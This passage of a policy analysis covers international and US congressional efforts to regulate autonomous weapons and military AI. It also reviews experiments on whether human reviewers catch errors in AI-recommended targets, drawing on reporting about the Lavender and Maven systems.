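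This limit on targets is the strongest part of the ICRC's case, because software could plausibly check it. Its military drawback is that an army could protect itself from autonomous weapons by driving to the front in civilian lorries instead of military vehicles. The ban on targeting people raises a different difficulty, because most tanks have people in them. The ICRC's proposal depends on what the sensors are set to detect, so it would forbid an attack on a person on foot but allow one on an armoured car with its crew inside.

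### The rolling text

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was only provisional, but it shows how specific the draft had become. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that weapons complied with international law. States were to achieve this through five measures:

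- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics;
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning as it goes;
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
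- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

None of these requires a person to approve each target. The fourth does not require an override, since a munition that disables itself when its time runs out would comply. But a limit on the number of engagements goes beyond what the Pentagon's 2023 Directive expressly requires, and it caps how many mistaken attacks a drone can make before a person has to reconsider.

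Other sections covered testing, training, automation bias, and new legal reviews after significant modifications. States had to ensure that individuals were accountable and that incidents were investigated. Most of the practical measures used the word "should", while the prohibitions and accountability duties used firmer language.

Many delegations thought this was enough to begin negotiating. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said so in a joint statement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A joint paper that November, published by the United Nations (2025), called the text a "sufficient basis" for fulfilling the group's mandate. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text, 66 of them parties to the Convention.

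### What the final report lost

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. By then the text contained much less than earlier drafts.

The chair made some of the cuts. On 3 September he told delegates that he had removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Switzerland's delegate called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward and urged the others not to dilute it.

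The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats weakened the text the next day, pushing through large changes in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the report. A fuller summary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

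| Clause in earlier drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Use only against objects that are military by nature | Gone before the draft of July 2026 |
| No making or transferring of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | The chair removed it by 3 September |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Cut on the last day, at American and Russian urging |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Cut on the last day, at American and Russian urging |
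| Human review of military targets that AI has identified | Cut on the last day, at American and Russian urging |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Absent from the final report, according to France |
| No change of mission parameters by the weapon itself | Limits absent from the final report, according to France |

The Post pointed out that the Pentagon's 2023 Directive contains provisions similar to several that the Americans helped to delete. One reasonable explanation is that a government may be happy to follow a practice it can revise at home without wanting other states to hold it to the same words. The chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not regard terms such as those on predictability as agreed terms in the law of war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reported that Washington wanted flexibility even in a non-binding text,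 including on human judgment. The American delegates may also not have wanted to endorse clauses that the Pentagon was about to rewrite.

In the report, the group did agree on a common description of these weapons, after years of failing to do so. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. The description depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its makers intended. It therefore appears to cover munitions with an autonomous mode that their operators have orders not to use, which the 2023 Directive left unclear.

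On the last day, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair also explained what it means for people to choose a "specific group of targets". The term covers a particular formation that the attackers have identified, but not a class of objects within which the weapon selects its own targets. The Directive makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

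The description may also cover more than the diplomats meant. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, whereas the final one requires only that the parts operate together. In a modern network, a sensor may find a target, a program may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack it. Sari argues that each of these parts might then count as a component of a weapon and need legal review. Those parts could include some decision-support software that the United States does not review. The chair, however, maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

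The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". The United States praised the paragraphs on human control as a critical advance. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Panama regretted that the report no longer included guidance on how to apply judgment and control in practice.

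### November 2026 and the consensus rule

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, a meeting they hold about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.

A decision under the Convention passes only if no party objects. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, although Russia had already held up the conference by blocking the agenda. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, "protocol" became "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain, and then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

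At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were removed by half past three, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. The parties will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

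The group's mandates show some progress. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they want the instrument itself. But any party can still block the text, its legal form or its adoption.

Russia and the United States have reasons to oppose negotiations on a protocol, even though it would bind only the countries that accept it. A treaty that most countries had joined would make their weapons harder to sell and to use alongside allies, and over time it might help create customary law.

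JURIST reported that Stop Killer Robots had recorded 98 states at the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against. Even the lower figure does not show how many states would join, because a state that is open to negotiations may not accept the resulting instrument.

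In the UN General Assembly a majority is enough, and the results look very different.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the second set up consultations in New York. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms among other things that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, which matters when police use them. None of the three resolutions is legally binding. The American vote changed when the administration changed.

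States that want a treaty could take it to the Assembly, or negotiate among themselves. Both routes have worked before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by vote. A group of willing states negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. But Russia joined neither treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Løvold thinks that serious supporters must now go elsewhere. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned in September against leaving the Convention, because the major military powers take part in it.

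Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. This would bypass a refusal to start negotiations, though the conference would probably still follow the custom of adopting texts by consensus.

### The American alternative

The United States has its own model for international rules, the State Department's 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, train personnel to understand a system's limits, test systems for well-defined uses, be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses of AI.

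The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is wider in scope than the Geneva text because it covers all military AI, including decision-support systems. It contains no prohibition and no request for governments to report what they have done. The State Department's latest published list of endorsing states, from November 2024, has 58 states and does not include China or Russia.

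It is unclear how much weight the Trump administration still gives the declaration. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a new set of voluntary principles, but the United States and China did not. Yet in Geneva that September, the American delegate asked for voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law of war, the kind of cooperation the declaration was meant to encourage. The delegate also asked for more meeting days and for expert subgroups on legal and technical points.

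### Control or judgment

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It was concerned about a person pressing a button because a computer indicates a target, without really knowing what the weapon will hit. The Pentagon uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," which the United States has defended in Geneva ever since.

The best argument for meaningful control starts from the law that both sides accept. A commander can judge at noon that an attack on an empty road would be proportionate. If the weapon is still searching at three o'clock, when refugees have filled the road, the situation she judged no longer exists. Control keeps her judgment valid by limiting how much the circumstances can differ from those she considered, or by letting her stop the weapon. The term "appropriate" sets no such minimum, and because the state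 using the weapon decides what is appropriate, it is hard to see how that state could ever breach the requirement.

The best argument for requiring human judgment rather than control is that control over a machine is only a means to the law's aim of protecting people, and sometimes a poor one. People are safer if force lands where a commander lawfully intended. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. A pilot has less control over a homing missile after launch than over an unguided bomb before release, but the missile usually hits fewer bystanders. The captain of the Vincennes had full manual control of his missiles when the ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On this view, a rule requiring more human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

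The ICRC's standard and the 2023 Directive would treat many weapons alike. A ship's automatic gun supervised by a sailor meets both. A munition that searches a valley for howitzers for forty minutes probably does too, if the commander knows the valley. However, the ICRC would ban a drone that hunts armed men in a town for an afternoon, while three officials could approve it under the Directive.

Rules can let the level of control vary by weapon without leaving the choice entirely to each state. The December 2025 draft had a workable method. It based the required level of control on context and listed limits on targets, time, area and engagements that officers and lawyers could check. Both "meaningful" and "appropriate" control need such a list, because a government could use either word to describe a glance at a screen.

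## What Congress made the Pentagon report, 2023 to 2025

In the NDAAs for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to report on how it was changing and applying the Directive, and later to assess its AI models. Congress didn't take a side in the argument over "control" and "judgment", and it stated its own policy only on nuclear weapons. For all other weapons, it let the Pentagon decide how much human involvement is needed.

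Members of Congress knew too little to write a standard with much confidence. They could not tell whether the Pentagon's senior review of weapons was too lax, too slow or unused. When negotiators finished the first of these Acts, DefenseScoop (2023) noted that the Pentagon had not confirmed whether any weapon had been through the review. A year later, DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described Pentagon officials as still "tight-lipped".

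### Changes to the Directive

Representative Andy Kim proposed the first reporting requirement in June 2023, in an amendment that the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (2023) handled as part of a package. The proposal became section 251 of the fiscal 2024 Act. According to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the Secretary of Defense must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of modifying Directive 3000.09 on what changed and why.

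The briefing comes after the change, so Congress may not hear of a weaker rule until it is already in force. The section also names only Directive 3000.09, while the later Acts add "or any successor". If the Pentagon cancelled the Directive and issued a new one under another number, its lawyers could argue, weakly, that the Pentagon had not modified anything. The later wording rules out that argument.

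The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 should eventually trigger this duty, but the Pentagon does not appear to have issued the update yet, so the 30 days have probably not started.

Without waiting for a briefing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the President signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including strikes that decision-support software had recommended. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether enemies might provoke accidents there to get American forces expelled. He requested answers by 26 June. Hegseth had no legal duty to reply, and no reply appears to be public.

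### Yearly lists of autonomous weapons

Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 Act requires a yearly report on the "approval and deployment" of lethal autonomous weapons. The first was due on 31 December 2025, and the duty ends on 31 December 2029. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, each report must list the weapons that:

- senior officials have approved under the Directive, with dates;
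- have received a waiver of senior review, with dates;
- are under review;
- officials reviewed and did not approve.

The lists follow the Directive's categories, so a ship's gun that is exempt from senior review would not appear on any of them as Congress first wrote them. This is a serious gap because the Pentagon decides which weapons are exempt, and Congress cannot check those decisions from lists that omit the exempt weapons. If a report is empty, the Pentagon may have no weapons that need review, or it may have classified them all as something else. Despite the word "deployment", none of the lists has to include how many weapons the forces have, where they are or what they have hit.

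The fiscal 2026 Act added legal reviews to the last three lists. The amended text requires the Pentagon to name the weapons but not to hand over its lawyers' reasoning. That is less than the visibility into the Pentagon's legal analysis that Kraus (2026) describes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The lists may now include some of the exempt weapons, because these still need a legal review under the 2023 Directive. Congress also asked the Pentagon to list any weapon that had received a waiver of legal review, so it seems to have thought such waivers were possible. It is unclear from the 2023 Directive whether they are.

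The Secretary chooses how far back the first report goes. Later reports cover only the time since the previous one.

### Notice of each waiver

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 Act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days whenever the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver for urgent military need. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon, and how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. Congress put this duty into the permanent code of military law, with no end date.

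In a war, thirty days is long enough for forces to field a weapon and use up the whole stock before the notice arrives. The duty to give notice may still have some effect beforehand, because an official who has to explain a waiver in writing has a reason to make sure the need is urgent.

The section does not cover extensions. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives review of a drone in March 2026 and expects the waiver to last six months. The committees get a notice by April, and the drone appears in that year's report. In September the Deputy Secretary extends the waiver to 2029. If the Pentagon regards this as the same waiver, it does not have to send a new notice. The next yearly reports need list only waivers granted since the previous report, so the drone can drop off the list while it remains in service without a senior review. To learn of the extension, someone on a committee would have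 to remember that the waiver was expected to last six months and ask about it.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the Act's AI provisions, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) identify this gap and propose that Congress require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected period, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. Both changes would be easy to draft and would require very little of the Pentagon.

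### A common assessment for AI models

The fiscal 2026 Act also covers AI outside weapons, including decision-support systems. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to form a team under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a common framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, and requirements for documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The Secretary must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

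Congress did not set a minimum level of performance. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since standards written into a statute go out of date and are hard to change, but they wanted more guidance on undefined terms such as "governance structures". More importantly, the section sets no consequence for a bad result, so the Pentagon could assess a targeting program, find it unreliable and keep using it without breaking this law.

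The timetable is also slow compared with how the Pentagon uses AI. The Maven Smart System brings intelligence and targeting data together on one screen. The official who must lead the new team, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The deadline for assessing Maven falls almost two years after that campaign began.

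AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) defines a major system as AI that meets three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is officially rated high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must use the AI each year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, which covers nearly everything. The definition excludes AI used only for research or testing.

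Maven had more than 50,000 users in May 2026. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million according to Stanley, and five days later another official gave a figure of 1.4 million in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). Both easily pass the 500-user test. A personnel system with 600 users could also meet the definition, but a program that forty analysts in a special operations unit used to choose whom to strike would not, however many deaths it contributed to. The team's framework is meant for all the models the Pentagon uses, so it could cover the analysts' program, but the section does not require an assessment of that program or set a deadline for one.

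It is also unclear what counts as one system. Stanley reported that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, and that some of these agents give guidance on the law of armed conflict. If the Pentagon counts the platform as a single system, its user numbers cover all of these agents. If it counts each agent separately, most probably have too few users, because the average GenAI.mil user would have to use 25 agents for every agent to have 500 users.

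### The steering committee

Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence. The Act does not define that term, but it usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* lists the members, who are mostly the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's under secretaries. The co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary, who grants waivers under the Directive, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in every senior review.

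The committee must draw up safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision making" in the use of advanced AI, and assess whether people could override such systems by technical or other means. Of the reporting and assessment duties, these come closest to addressing human control. However, the committee only has to produce a strategy, and the safeguards apply only "to the extent practical". The 2023 Directive does not attach that qualification to its standard of human judgment.

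The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It expires eleven months after that deadline, with no further report due. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the deadline, and they note that it has no staff or budget of its own. They worry that its very senior members will delegate the work to subordinates who cannot settle disagreements.

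The unclassified part of this report must be made public, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). None of the other reporting duties described here requires publication.

### Security

An operator can't rely on a model's evidence to make sound judgments if an enemy has secretly altered the model. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for companies that develop, store or host its AI. The requirements must cover insider threats, tampering, corrupted training data and the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Contractors with the most capable systems would have to protect those systems about as well as the government protects its own national security systems.

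AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) sets a date for a status update but not for finishing these requirements. It also requires the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The companion section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Pentagon also had to report remaining weaknesses to the Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026.

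### The deadlines so far

| Duty | Deadline | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| First yearly report on autonomous weapons (section 1066) | 31 December 2025 | No published copy |
| Steering committee set up (1535) | 1 April 2026 | No sign of it by 30 June |
| Assessment team set up (1533) | 1 June 2026 | No confirmation |
| Security policy (1512) and status update (1513) | 16 June 2026 | No confirmation |
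| Report on security weaknesses (1512) | 31 August 2026 | No published copy |
| Lead offices for types of AI use named (1533) | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |

The Pentagon may have met all of these deadlines. It does not have to announce most of these steps publicly, and Basumallik and colleagues, who looked for signs of the steering committee, do not treat the lack of an announcement as cause for concern. Stanley mentioned neither the committee nor the assessment team in his May statement. The omission of the committee is slightly more significant, because the committee was due six weeks earlier, while the team's deadline had not yet passed.

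The briefing requirement in section 1533 also has a weakness. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, so it does not have to brief Congress on a step it never completes.

### What a duty to report can do

The "congressional defense committees" are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and the Senate. Their members and staff receive the reports on autonomous weapons and the notices of waivers. Both must be unclassified, but the committees do not have to publish them. The Pentagon may add a classified annex, which could well include details such as what a drone can recognise or what emergency justified a waiver. Members could then read those details but not discuss them in an open hearing, which would make it harder to build support for a new law.

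The Pentagon faces no automatic penalty for missing a reporting deadline. American courts have generally declined to enforce duties to report to Congress, so enforcement is left to Congress, and what it asks the Pentagon depends heavily on which members take an interest. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the steering committee within 60 days. The letter, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), asked almost entirely about China's progress in AI and included no questions about human override.

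Congress first required the Pentagon to report changes to the Directive, then approvals, and then individual waivers. These reports may have helped Congress ask better questions. But none of these sections requires the Pentagon to report a mistaken strike, so the committees could receive every document on time and still not learn from them whether the weapons work as the reviewers expected.

Congress used stronger tools elsewhere in the fiscal 2026 Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with case-by-case exceptions. Section 1509 limits funding for a programme to link the services' command networks until the Secretary delivers a framework for guiding the investment. Congress could have withheld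 funds in the same way until it received the first list of autonomous weapons.

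## Whether human reviewers catch errors in AI-selected targets

Most rules on human control assume that a person reviewing a machine's output will notice its mistakes. The reports Congress has ordered will not test this assumption, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept a wrong answer without enough checking, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Algorithm aversion can lead them to reject a correct answer because a machine produced it. This can also lead to deaths, for example if an analyst dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school.

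### Experiments on military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The researchers varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was right.

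Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 19% among people least familiar with AI from the news, friends and similar sources, 29% among those with moderate familiarity, and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

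However, switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the advice. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%. Cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, while the survey group hardly reacted.

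The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include those in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers who took the test three years after the public did, and their practice score was 77%, compared with 52% for the public. In the statistical model, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who followed wrong advice, so the study does not show that lessons about AI made the difference.

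Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for about two-thirds of a second each. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random before they chose whether to fire a missile.

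When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and the instructions had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

One likely reason for the difference is that cadets in the easier aircraft rounds could find the answer in the picture, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Those who stuck to their choice had also been more confident to begin with. By analogy, an analyst who can open the original drone video is in the cadets' position, while one who sees only a name and a confidence score is closer to Holbrook's participants.

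Software that highlights possible targets does not always help trained personnel find them. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty US personnel whose job includes searching sonar scans for threats on the seabed. The software missed some targets and raised false alarms. When rested, the operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the software and 78.7% without it, and the software did not reduce their false alarms. During 24 hours without sleep, they kept finding about as many targets, but their confidence ratings became a less reliable guide to whether they were right. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat.

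Targeting also involves weighing lives, and there may be no correct answer to check a recommendation against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, then faced an imagined war in which saving soldiers meant that civilians would die. When advised to minimise total deaths, even if more civilians died, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and 28 of those 30 changed again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. But the cadets' answers depended heavily on the latest recommendation, and assessing whether an attack is proportionate calls for a similar judgment.

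### Experts and wrong advice

Medical studies provide more evidence about experts, because researchers can compare doctors' answers with an agreed diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

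*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from mid-2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT advice, and the other half could consult advice to which the researchers had added errors in three of the cases.

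Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 adults whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance, half of which was wrong. Their study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, had a co-author from Britain's defence laboratory.

| Participants | Accuracy with correct advice or none | Accuracy with misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
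| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Physicians trained in AI | 85% | 73% |
| Adults judging faces | 67% | 55% |
| Drone simulation, laboratory | 72% | 54% |
| Drone simulation, online | 65% | 41% |

The physicians' result looks mild partly because it averages all six cases, only three of which contained errors. The advice in the drone simulation was random, so some of it was right by chance.

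Experience protected the radiologists only partly, so a senior officer who approves a target may still have missed a mistake. Pearson and colleagues told half of their participants that the guidance came from people and the other half that it came from AI. Participants who thought it came from people followed wrong guidance in an average of 16.7 of 40 cases, almost as often as those who thought it came from AI (17.9). Replacing the software with a human analyst would therefore not remove the problem. But a faulty model can repeat the same mistake across a thousand targets, while analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another.

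These experiments also gave people many chances to become suspicious, because usually between a third and a half of the advice was wrong. Armed forces would probably not field a system that makes so many errors, and rarer errors are easier to miss.

### Lavender

The best-known account of human review in war is Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, which the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham relied on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the publications shared their material with the Guardian.

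In a report quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure it was a man. According to the report, the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases, and early in the war it did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence. Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, cites the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

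In an official statement quoted by The Cove, the army said that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures "baseless in fact".

Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also say that reports that reviewers had only seconds to check a target were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, the main decision was the confidence threshold, which commanders set before any individual review. A careful analyst who followed a lax threshold would still have approved many of the wrong people.

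The two sides agree that Lavender exists and that intelligence staff used it in their work on targets. The army does not appear to have published records showing how long reviews took or how often reviewers found mistakes.

If the figures of 37,000 people and 10% were both right, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though not all of them would have been attacked. The testimony points to a bigger problem with what the reviewers checked than with how long they took. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with the same name as a fighter or one with only a loose connection to Hamas, even if the reviewer spent an hour on it instead of 20 seconds.

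### Maven and language models in the war with Iran

The Pentagon says Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video, helped American forces strike the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which about 20 people using Maven performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite Bloomberg's report that in the Iran war the software brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

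Such savings weaken error-checking. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). He said planners now ask AI which targets to choose, what to attack them with, and how to put the strikes together. He also thinks it is almost impossible to understand how the AI reaches its decisions. Clark is an outside analyst, so his account is not an official description of Maven.

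The role of commercial language models is less certain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven during the war, citing a Washington Post report of 4 March 2026. It is unclear from this description whether Claude proposed targets or did other work, such as summarising reports that analysts already had.

The difference affects which errors a reviewer can catch. If image-recognition software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, an analyst can look at the image. If a language model condenses forty intelligence reports into a paragraph and leaves out the one saying that a barracks is now a clinic, the paragraph may still read well. The analyst would have to open the original reports to discover the omission, and the summary was meant to save that work. The aircraft experiments did not test such omissions, because participants only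 had to judge the advice they were shown.

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that targeting errors occurred in the campaign and that it is unclear whether analysts could properly assess the AI's recommendations. But errors in an AI-assisted campaign may come from old data, human decisions or the software. The group also argues that automation bias and short decision times systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The experiments do not support such a general claim, because the West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received.

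### The time it takes to review 1,000 targets

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and one person reviews them all. At 20 seconds each, the work takes

1,000 × 20 = 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

At ten minutes each, it takes 10,000 minutes, or almost 167 hours. That is nearly a week without a break.

| Time per target | Total for one reviewer | Reviewers needed to finish in eight hours |
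|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 hour 23 minutes | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 5 hours 33 minutes | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 166 hours 40 minutes | 21 |

The five-second row uses the minimum delay that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough time to stop a weapon plainly heading for the wrong ship, but it is not enough to read the evidence about a building.

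Ten-minute reviews would take fewer people than the table may suggest. Checking the 13,000 Iranian targets for ten minutes each would have taken about 2,170 hours. The official figure covers ten weeks or more, so about four people on eight-hour shifts could have done this work. The true number would be higher, because reviewers would also have to check targets that commanders later rejected, and because the work comes in bursts. But even 1,000 targets in one day would need only 21 reviewers, a small number for a force that once assigned 2,000 people to a similar task. Whether to conduct short reviews of fixed targets, such as buildings and bunkers, is therefore largely a staffing choice. Ten-minute reviews are harder for mobile missile launchers, which may drive away in five minutes.

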